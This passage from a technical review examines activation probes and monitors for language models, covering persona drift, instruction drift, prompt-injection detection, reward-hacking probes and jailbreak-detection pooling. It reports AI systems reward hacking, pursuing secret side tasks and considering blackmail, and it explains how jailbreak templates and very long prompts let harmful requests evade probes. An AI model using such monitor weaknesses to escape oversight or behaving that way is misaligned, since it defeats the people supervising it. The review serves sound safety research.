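This pattern is better explained by a response to the current input than by accumulated drift. If each message pushed the persona a little further, the latest message should predict the change well. If the persona's position depends only on the latest message, the change also depends on the previous message, which the regression doesn't include. Suppose messages explain 65% of the variance in position, and the positions predicted from successive messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variance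 in the change, close to the observed value.

However, the regression can't rule out an effect of history. An embedding easily distinguishes coding from therapy, so part of the high R² may reflect the subject of the conversation. The simulated user also reacts to earlier replies, so a late message partly depends on them. A cleaner test would send the same late message with and without the preceding conversation and compare the positions.

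One case study does show that the assistant persona can return. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back, while questions about the character's background pushed it away again. Once back in the assistant's range, it refused a request about fake passports in half of the sampled replies, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

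The stability during coding may not extend to other questions asked afterwards. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions with AI agents, most of them software work. It copied the context at various points and used each copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it likes best. In a fresh chat, a model may answer that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it may name Python. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than they did with a context of meaningless filler.

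This effect often appeared at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the particular history mattered little. Early and late snapshots may have contained similar amounts of text, which would weaken the evidence against accumulation. Ding and colleagues describe the contexts as about 30,000 characters long, and the longest session, with 9,643 agent steps, would far exceed that. The study measured only answers, not hidden states.

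Conversations between models can settle into a characteristic state. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started in a region shared by all the models and moved to one specific to that model, even when neither copy had a side to defend. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano easily shifted towards the style of its partners.

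Ko and Geiping also report Anthropic's observation that two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies in the other's last message. The drift would then be an effect of the text rather than of a persisting internal state. The debate study can't be used to tell these two possibilities apart, because it computes its trajectories from embeddings of the finished text.

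### Harmful answers and activation capping

Distance from the assistant end is only a rough warning sign of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used role prompts to place the models at 2,750 starting points, then asked 440 harmful questions from each. The position during the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at r = 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. A demon gives more harmful answers than an angel, although both are about equally far from the assistant. The role prompt was still in the context for the second question, so it could have caused both the position and the harmful answers.

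Activation capping tests whether the position itself matters. At chosen layers, it changes every hidden state that has moved too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest projection allowed. If h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If v has length 1, τ is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the update adds 1.5v and brings the projection back to 2. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of responses, and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

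Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best using these same tests, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high. When they replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged delusions or social withdrawal, the capped models hedged more and suggested contact with other people.

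None of this shows how the persona changes within a response. The published curves average over all tokens in each turn, so a response that moves steadily from 4 to 0 along the axis looks the same as one that stays at 2. The cap applies at every token, so its success doesn't show where in the response it was needed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and also averages over the whole response.

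No one appears to have published a token-by-token curve of projections onto the Assistant Axis through a response of several thousand tokens. Such a curve would need its own checks, because the axis is computed from averages over whole responses and would be used as a frozen probe at each position. It would also need to account for content, since the main persona directions explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in hidden states from ordinary chat responses, and much of the rest probably reflects subject and syntax.

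### Standing instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the classic experiment on instruction drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and scored the answer automatically, for example with a language detector for "Always reply in French". Averaged over 200 conversations, adherence fell substantially. Each copy also began to follow the other's system prompt, which could affect it only through the other's messages.

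The researchers suspected that attention to the system prompt was declining. In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply between replies. If the model attended equally to all tokens, the share would decline smoothly, whether the model or the user wrote the new text. Their explanation is that, under simplifying assumptions, the hidden states of the model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions set by the system prompt, while a user's text widens that range.

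If this holds generally, a model should follow an instruction better in one long response than in a conversation of the same length. The evidence comes from only one attention head and 12 conversations. Xiang found that attention to the prompt declined within a single long text, but that text was human-written. In the geometric account, such text resembles a user's messages more than the model's own output, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

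Increasing attention to the system prompt improves adherence. Li, Liu and colleagues replaced the system prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaled down the other weights to keep the total at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. For a given drop in score on a general knowledge test, this method preserved adherence at least as well as repeating the system prompt did.

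The improvement doesn't prove that declining attention caused the drift. Xiang compared an attention boost that grows with the length of the text, to cancel the decline, with a constant boost of the same average size. In multi-turn conversations, the growing boost tended to improve adherence, but no more than the constant one did. A mild growing boost also made the model echo its instructions.

A small exploratory study of 26 dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B suggests that the model stops following instructions suddenly rather than gradually. In 14 dialogues, the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 tested safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instruction in 21 dialogues. In 20 of these, the change was abrupt, most often around turn 10.

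Abrupt failures are compatible with the smooth decline in the earlier experiment. If adherence fails completely at a different round in each of eight conversations, the average falls in a straight line. But the exploratory study recorded hidden states only every five turns, so a change spread over several turns could look like a jump. A ban on contractions also can't be partly followed, since the first contraction breaks it.

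In that study, the hidden states gave only weak early warning of failure. At turn 5, they predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether a dialogue would fail. This matches 10 correct predictions for the 14 contraction dialogues. Nine of those dialogues failed, so always predicting failure would have been right 9 times.

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, did take measurements at every token of a single generation. Their index combines falling attention to the prompt, unusual uncertainty about the next token, and the distance

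D(t) = ‖h(t) − h(0)‖,

where h(0) is the hidden state at the last prompt token. In models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the index predicted repetition and poorer task performance well. The distance is hard to interpret as a loss of the instruction, however. It depends heavily on which token the model has just read, and it can grow without any movement along the direction that represents the instruction. In the experiment that varied context length, the plotted curves cover only 60 tokens.

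### The task being carried out

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker, a method for detecting prompt injections in outside text such as web pages. They record the hidden state at the last input token twice and subtract:

Δ = h(user's task and outside text) − h(user's task alone).

In both cases, the prompt ends by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, although the method may work without this. In six models, a linear classifier on Δ separated clean texts from texts containing injected instructions with an AUROC above 0.99. It also worked on jailbreaks and malicious requests, which were not in its training data.

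The labels record whether the text contained an injected instruction, not whether the model obeyed it, and all the readings come before the response begins. *DriftNet* (2026), which instead detects injections from an agent's logged actions, cites a warning that such probes can score near-perfectly by picking up irrelevant differences between clean and attacked inputs. A probe that works on the prompt may also fail later, as some frozen injection probes did in the Persistent SAE experiments.

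A hidden state can also encode which task a model has been given without being able to make the model perform it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma 3 models examples of simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, in a question-and-answer format. A linear probe could identify the task at nearly every formatting token after the first complete example. But when the researchers copied the hidden state from one token into a prompt without examples, the model usually performed the task only if that token was the colon just before the answer.

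The copied state often stopped working partway through longer outputs. When the answer required several different tasks in a row, the copied state typically supported only the first, and states for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. The signal that identifies a task therefore does not reliably show when the model is ready to carry it out. These outputs were only a few words long, and copying one state at one layer would miss information spread over several tokens or layers.

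Much of the evidence on goal drift in agents concerns behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents trade shares to maximise a hedge fund's profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But they often drifted too when their context contained a record of a weaker agent drifting, which again suggests that the influence comes through the text.

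A few newer studies read activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probes that predict the next moves of GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation task. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move with 66% accuracy. Five-move sequences were easier to predict from hidden states before the reasoning, but accuracy was only 7.3%. The study's baseline, random guessing among four directions, would get 25% for one move and 0.1% for five. Real paths often repeat a direction, so a simple guess would probably beat that baseline. Still, the results suggest that reasoning makes the next move easier to read from the activations and the longer plan harder to read.

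*Telling FIBS* (2026) examines agents that have secret instructions to carry out a side task. Its positive examples are all steps from the point where the agent starts the side task, and its negative examples are the earlier steps and all steps of honest agents. The secret instruction is present from the beginning, so a probe that only detects the instruction would raise false alarms before the side task starts. Position could still help the probe, because the positive steps always come later than the negative steps of the same run. The comparison therefore needs honest steps at matched depths.

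### Reward hacking during a response

Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task, for example by stuffing an answer with keywords. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked a signal for it through individual responses. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on examples of reward hacking, on ordinary instructions, or on mixtures of the two. They then trained a linear classifier on sparse-autoencoder features to distinguish the version of each model trained only on reward hacking from the version trained only on ordinary instructions. They plotted the classifier's average score for each 64-token block of reasoning, up to 512 tokens.

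| Model | Score during the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | High at the start, then gradually falling |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rising sharply towards the end |
| Falcon3-7B, 5% or 10% hacking examples | Rising late |
| Falcon3-7B, more hacking examples | More even throughout |

These patterns were similar across reasoning lengths. With thresholds set for the average score, a monitor that reads only the opening would tend to miss Qwen's signal, and one that reads only the end would do worse on Llama. The paper's summary that the signal often appears early and persists therefore fits some of these models better than others.

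The curves are hard to interpret because the classifier's labels identify which version of the model produced a token, not whether the model was exploiting the grading at that point. A high score may therefore reflect the style or subject of the fine-tuning examples. The classifier agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgements of whole answers written without reasoning, with F1 between 0.76 and 0.95 for the mixed versions, but this doesn't validate the timing of its scores within an answer.

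A rising or falling score could also reflect a common shift unrelated to reward hacking. The ordinary versions' scores stayed low, but probabilities near zero can hide such a shift, as in the refusal-cliff curves. Wilhelm and colleagues used the same classifier at every depth, so Llama's score could also have declined because the representation faded or because it rotated away from the direction the classifier measures.

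The researchers also found that average scores were higher with reasoning than with direct answers in Llama and Falcon versions trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples. In Qwen, the effect was weaker or negative. They interpret the increases as evidence that reasoning amplifies reward hacking. However, the monitor read the reasoning in one condition and the final answer in the other, so the difference may come from the kind of text it read. Running the monitor on the final answers in both conditions would show whether reasoning changed them.

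## Monitors that read only the prompt or the first tokens

A probe at the last prompt token needs less compute than almost any other monitor, and it lets an operator block a harmful response before the model writes any of it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found that running a model over the prompt took about 1.2% of the time needed to write a response and have another model judge it. But an operator who relies on such a probe assumes that the model's internal state at the end of the prompt already determines the character of the response.

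Whether it can do so depends partly on how the model picks its tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely token, so the prompt determines the whole response, although a probe may still fail to find the outcome in the hidden state. Under random sampling, the same prompt can lead to harmful and harmless responses. It then fixes only a probability,

q(x) = P(harmful response | prompt x),

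and no monitor that reads only the prompt can do better than to rank prompts by q.

### Forecasts from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. These properties included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce, and whether the answer to a hard question would be correct. They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. The networks beat random guessing on all six properties, even on prompts from a different dataset, where they were less accurate. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models were far less accurate than the networks.

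Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompt alone reveals much about the response. For example, a request for an essay will get a longer answer than a yes-or-no question. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used a better control, a probe on a smaller model that had not written the responses. Llama 3.3 70B responded to 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. It asked for clarification on 42 of them and mostly complied with the rest. A linear probe on Llama at the last prompt token predicted which it would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The same kind of probe on the smaller model, which had 1 billion parameters, reached 0.72. More than half of the improvement over chance was therefore possible without access to the model that wrote the responses.

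In this case, the prompt almost determined the outcome. The original responses came from a commercial service with its default sampling settings, and when Jalal-Kamali reran half of the prompts with greedy decoding, 48 of 50 responses got the same label. Adding the direction that separates the two groups raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%, and deleting it cut the share by more than half. Deleting a random direction changed almost nothing. These edits applied throughout the response, so they don't show that the prompt's state alone was responsible. A clarifying question also tends to appear within the first sentence, so the prediction only has to reach a short way ahead.

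Broad properties of a response seem much easier to forecast than its exact wording. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict future tokens and found signs of planning in rhyming verse but not in general text. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that a model's internal states while it reads the prompt predict whether it will decline to answer a question or break a required format. The paper turns these predictions into warnings using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble the held-out ones, and an attacker can write prompts that don't.

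Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at evenly spaced points in the response. For the choice of animal, they stopped just before the model named it. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on local wording, and that the outcome becomes clearer as context accumulates. But they reused the probes without refitting them, so the drop may reflect a rotation of the representation rather than a loss of information. The recovery at the end is less surprising, since by then the text generated so far narrows down the animal or the answer.

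### One token into the response

*ForeSight* makes its prediction after a single response token. Its labels describe the finished response, and it keeps only responses on which three judge models agreed. For each layer, a sparse linear classifier selects the most useful entries of the hidden state. The method groups entries that rise and fall together, averages each group, and passes the averages from all layers to a small neural network. This reduces 92,160 numbers to 648 and raises F1 on one benchmark by about five points.

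Across five benchmarks, the average F1 was 73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 77 for Qwen3-8B. A text classifier trained on the first ten response tokens with the same labels scored 45 and 48, about what it would get by calling every response harmless. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety classifier that saw the prompt and ten response tokens, scored 62 and 55. The hidden state after one token therefore seems to contain information that the text of the first ten tokens does not.

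The comparison with Latent Guard, another hidden-state method, is less convincing. Latent Guard reads the same first-token states without the selection and grouping, and its F1 averaged 63 and 49. But the accuracies reported alongside these scores imply that the F1 for *ForeSight* is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, while the F1 for Latent Guard covers only the harmful class. On the harmful class, *ForeSight* would average about 58 on Qwen3-8B instead of 77, and its lead on Llama would shrink to a few points.

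Some of the test sets are also tiny. The Qwen3-8B results on the HarmEval benchmark are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful, in which the detector caught the harmful response and raised one false alarm. The CatQA results are consistent with a test set of 103 responses, three of them harmful, of which the detector caught one. The Llama results rest on many more harmful responses, but the detector transferred poorly between benchmarks. When it was trained on one benchmark and tested on the other four, its average F1 was between 42 and 59.

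A classifier trained at the first response token stayed accurate at later tokens in Llama but became less accurate in Qwen. If that test used the same HarmEval responses, the decline could come from a single harmful response. The classifier also did worse at the last prompt token than at the first response token. The paper takes this as a sign that the first response token adds information, but the classifier wasn't retrained for the prompt token, so a rotation or common shift in the representations could also explain the difference. Refitting the probe at the last prompt token would settle this and help interpret the overlap between harmful and harmless classes at depth 0 in the plots from *Any-Depth Alignment*.

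### Requests in disguise

Doda tested last-token probes on harmful requests from a safety benchmark, both in plain form and inside jailbreak templates, which surround a request with role play or other framing. The probes had been trained only on plain harmful and benign prompts. The table shows the share of prompts flagged by these probes and by an alternative that reads the whole user message.

| Model | Plain requests, last token | Disguised requests, last token | Disguised requests, whole message | Benign XSTest prompts, last token | Benign XSTest prompts, whole message |
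|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Enlarging the probe did not reliably improve its detection of disguised requests. The probes first compress the hidden state to 64 numbers, and widening this to 1,024 raised detection by six points in Llama but lowered it by eight in OLMo3. Doda then examined the direction from benign prompts to the disguised requests that the probe missed. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lay in the 64 dimensions that the probe uses, compared with about 1.6% for a random direction, so the probe discarded nearly all of the difference between these requests and benign prompts.

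The same probes could often detect the request earlier in the prompt. Doda located the request's original wording in 35% to 55% of the missed prompts, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe fired on at least one token of the request but not at the end of the prompt. In Llama, the average score was 0.998 at the highest-scoring token of the request and 0.174 at the last token of the prompt. With plain requests, the score stayed high to the end.

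This suggests that the probe was applied at the wrong position, but the score for the request is a maximum over many tokens. When Doda took the maximum over the whole prompt, the probe flagged every disguised request and also every benign XSTest prompt. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores elsewhere are unreliable. A single fixed token, such as the start marker with its very large norm, could cause every prompt to be flagged. The comparison still needs a control, which is the highest score over a stretch of similar length in harmless prompts.

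Doda's alternative compares whole sequences. It reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to benign ones. Each model assumes that every token belongs to one of two unobserved regimes, each with its own mean and variance, and that the text switches between them with fixed probabilities. For a prompt with T tokens z₁, …, z_T, the score is

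s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)].

Dividing by T makes the score a per-token average, which limits the influence of any one unusual token. The models also learn from every position instead of only the last. They caught 90% to 95% of the disguised requests that the last-token probe had missed, and flagged fewer than half as many benign prompts as that probe did.

Doda attributes the improvement to the trajectory, meaning how the hidden states change along the prompt. A plain average over all tokens might do as well, but Doda doesn't report one. The benign prompts also weren't written in jailbreak templates, so a detector that only reacts to the templates' unusual language would get a similar result. Harmless requests in the same templates would be a useful test.

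### Harmful requests and harmful responses

A probe that misses a disguised request isn't necessarily wrong about the response, because the model may still refuse. Doda's labels describe requests, but a prompt monitor meant to predict behaviour needs labels for responses. Li and colleagues compared detecting harmful requests with predicting harmful responses on the same items. In their main experiment, probes had an average AUROC of 0.98 for requests and 0.83 for responses. Safety classifiers that read the text scored 0.90 and 0.84, respectively.

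Li and colleagues also tried several readout positions. Moving from the prompt to the first response token, or to the average over the first eight, changed the AUROC for harmful responses by less than 0.01 in the three models they tested with repeated runs. How they trained the probes mattered more. They trained one set to detect harmfulness and refusal on a separate collection of examples, taking the response readings from newly generated eight-token continuations, and then applied these probes to the opening of other, longer responses. They trained a second set on judged responses of the same kind as those in the test. The best probes of the second set scored 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for the first. The two sets differed in both their labels and the source of their text, so the gap can't be attributed to the mismatch in training text alone.

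These numbers come from flawed data, in which item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and some requests appeared in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second study without these flaws and trained new probes to predict harmful responses from the last prompt token. AUROC was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.90 for Mistral-7B and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. In one example, the user asked for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt 0.998, and the probe for harmful responses scored it 0.069.

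This is good evidence that harmful responses can be predicted from the prompt, and it doesn't depend on separating harmful requests from harmless ones. On harmful requests alone, AUROC was still 0.97 for Llama, though only 0.81 for Mistral. If the scores for harmful and harmless responses were Gaussian with equal spread, a monitor that raises false alarms on 1% of harmless responses would catch about two thirds of the harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.97, but only 14% at 0.81. The models used greedy decoding, so each prompt fully determined the response.

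Fomin, David and LeVi (2026), in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, report less success at predicting harmful text or actions just before they occur. They tested three methods, each on a different model:

- In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a direction separated a fine-tuned version from the base model perfectly. Yet it never crossed its alarm threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text.
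- In Llama-3.1-8B, probes at the end of an unsafe opening identified the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points above always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject and testing on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.
- In Gemma-3-27B, the researchers followed directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The projections made sense, but in two versions of the scenario that began identically, the hidden states were indistinguishable until the first difference in the input. Steering along unrelated directions, such as those for cats or weather, also weakened the case that the emotions had a specific effect.

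The Qwen result depends on a fixed threshold, so a shift common to all the scores could explain it. The Llama result is a bigger problem for monitoring, because it shows that a probe can easily learn the subject instead of the behaviour. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* reports the same mistake with a computer-using agent. A probe scored 0.998 on screens with injected instructions, but its labels recorded only whether the screen contained a place for the injection, not whether the agent recognised the instructions as malicious.

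The Gemma result is different in kind, because no probe could have distinguished the two versions before their inputs first differed, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

### The limit set by sampling

A prompt monitor can fail because the prompt did not determine the response, or because it did but the probe read the wrong token or the wrong direction. A better probe can fix only the second problem. To tell the two apart, a researcher can sample many responses to the same prompt at the temperature used in deployment (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). If nearly all of them are harmful and the probe gave a low score, the probe is at fault. If only half are harmful, the prompt did not determine whether the response would be harmful.

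Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures. Each response was judged a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one of these verdicts. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. At temperature 1, an average of 7.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to a request differed from the most common verdict for it, so a monitor that correctly predicted each request's most common verdict would still be wrong about that share of individual responses. This error rate is high given that only about a fifth of all responses were not refusals.

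Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the variation. In Larsen's data, 5% to 12% of requests still changed verdict between greedy runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical when repeated. Processing a request alongside a different set of requests changes the order of additions inside the model, and the resulting rounding differences can flip a close choice between two tokens. These differences changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the safety verdicts.

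A monitor can have a high AUROC despite this limit. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 80 never lead to a harmful response, 10 always do, and 10 do half the time. A monitor that scores each prompt by its true q has an AUROC of 0.99. But a third of the harmful responses come from the ten uncertain prompts, and the monitor can block those only by also blocking an equal number of harmless responses.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for AI agents that attempt the same task repeatedly. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Scoring every attempt by its task's failure rate yields an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but exactly 0.5 within each task. Over a whole benchmark, such scores reached an AUROC of up to 0.945.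 More than 99.93% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC compared different tasks or different models, so the result barely depended on whether a monitor could tell a failing attempt from a successful one on the same task.

In comparisons between attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors that read the early part of a run had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, and hidden-state probes were similarly weak early on. Scores improved later in the run, but stopping attempts early saved resources only once this within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. These agents were trying to complete tasks rather than deciding whether to refuse, and a refusal is often settled much sooner. The same within-task comparison would still work equally well for harmful responses.

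Applied to a response, this test would use only prompts that sometimes lead to harm and sometimes don't. At depth 0, every response to such a prompt has the same hidden state, so any probe scores exactly 0.5, or chance, within the prompt. Refitting the probe at later depths would show when the outcome becomes readable. Resampling from each of those depths, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did within reasoning traces, would show when the outcome is settled. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) resamples in this way, with 20 continuations at each position, and defines a forking token as one that changes the typical continuation by more than a set amount. If the outcome is settled at token 5 but the probe detects it only at token 50, the probe is at fault. If the outcome is also settled only at token 50, no probe could have detected it earlier.

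Twenty samples can still miss a rare outcome. If a prompt leads to harm 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that all twenty samples will be harmless and the outcome will look settled. Resampling also can't show that the prompt's hidden states contain a forecast of the outcome. Under greedy decoding the outcome is fixed from the start, but the model may compute it only while writing, as seems to happen with some factual answers. Probing other prompt tokens and layers can help determine whether the forecast is there. Monitors that wait for part of the reasoning, like the probe of Chan and colleagues, avoid some of the problem because the model has done more of the computation by then.

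## Monitors that read the whole generation

When the same prompt can lead to a harmful or a harmless response, a monitor has to keep reading after the prompt ends. It produces hundreds or thousands of scores for one response. Its designers have to decide which tokens to label in training, which hidden states to read, how to combine the scores, and where to set the threshold.

### Labels for responses and tokens

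The easiest labels to collect cover a whole exchange (the prompt and the response together). This causes a problem for a monitor that has to score every token. If two responses open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, the paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. Ordinary training therefore pushes its score towards 0.5.

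Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how researchers at Anthropic avoided this. They average the probe's raw output, before the logistic function, over the last 16 tokens. With z̄ₜ for this average at token t, they minimise

Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where y is the label of the exchange, BCE is the cross-entropy loss, and τ is a constant that they set to 1. If z̄ₜ is −4 in the harmless opening and 4 in the dangerous part, an opening token gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of a dangerous one, so the loss barely penalises its low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the loss on the highest scores, which are the likely false alarms. The probe stopped the most jailbreaks when training used both the averaging and the weights.

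However, one high-scoring stretch in a harmful response is enough to make this loss small, so training does little to make the probe give high scores to the first harmful tokens.

Token labels deal with timing directly but are harder to obtain. Li, Sheng and colleagues built a token-labelled dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses for *From Judgment to Interference* (2025). A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers then marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in harmful sentences as harmful. About a third of the words in harmful responses received this label. The labels are rough, because a word such as "water" can be labelled harmful in one sentence and benign in the next.

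### Tokens and layers to read

A probe can read every new token's hidden states as the model computes them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe over all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Skipping tokens or layers would therefore save little computation. Their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did best when it read all layers.

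The residual stream may not be the best place for a monitor to read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* compares probes on the residual stream with probes on the attention and MLP updates, read before the model adds them to the stream. On exchanges about chemical weapons, probes on MLP updates scored 6.6 to 12 points higher than probes on the residual stream, using a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. Most studies of fading and rotation read the residual stream, so their results may not carry over to probes on MLP updates.

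### Pooling the readings

Let zₜ be the probe's raw output at token t in a text of T tokens. The table below gives five ways to pool these outputs, with a worked example. In the example, a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 4 at every token, and all other tokens score −4. The rolling mean uses a window of M = 10 tokens. Attention pooling takes its weights from a second learned score, mₜ, which is 5 higher inside the passage than outside it.

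| Pooling | Pooled score | T = 100 | T = 4,000 | T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ zₜ | −2.40 | −3.96 | −4.00 |
| Maximum | maxₜ zₜ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Rolling mean | maxₜ (zₜ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)/M, with m = M | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Softmax | Σₜ zₜ exp(zₜ) / Σₜ exp(zₜ) | 3.99 | 3.50 | −3.55 |
| Attention | Σₜ zₜ exp(mₜ) / Σₜ exp(mₜ) | 3.79 | −0.58 | −3.98 |

The mean is negative even at 100 tokens. Softmax pooling gives each harmful token about 3,000 times the weight of a benign one, so the passage outweighs the benign tokens until there are about 60,000 of them. With attention pooling, the ratio is about 150, and the passage outweighs only up to about 3,000 benign tokens. Attention pooling can do better if training produces a larger difference in mₜ, and it can give weight to informative tokens whose own scores are not high.

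The maximum never loses the passage, but it also picks up noise in benign text. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the highest of 100 readings lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 4,000 about 3.6. In Doda's experiments, taking the maximum over the prompt flagged every benign test prompt. A rolling mean reduces the noise but dilutes any passage shorter than its window. With a window of 40 tokens, the passage in the example would score 0.

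Averaging can still be the better choice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared these five methods and a last-token probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The task was to detect interactions that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with similar results, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes interactions and the best language-model classifier caught 55%.

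These interactions were short, averaging about 300 tokens according to *Segment-Level Coherence*. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Averaging suits a property spread over a short text, but not a brief harmful passage in a long one.

### Gemini probes on very long texts

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Most of each prompt was computer code, and the attacks contained a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. These probes read prompts instead of responses, but length affects pooling in the same way. One of the new designs, MultiMax, turns each hidden state into a vector y(t) with a small network and computes

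Σₕ maxₜ vₕ·y(t),

where each head h has its own learned vector vₕ. Another design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then the highest of these averages.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
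| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The paper introduces MultiMax to fix attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long texts. In its results, however, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed most of the attacks, as expected from dilution. MultiMax caught nearly all of the attacks, but with 20 heads it also flagged most of the harmless prompts. The researchers chose the rolling-window design for further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources.

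The thresholds for all the probes came from short prompts. A higher threshold might therefore have removed many of MultiMax's false alarms without missing many more attacks, but the two error rates alone can't show whether it would have.

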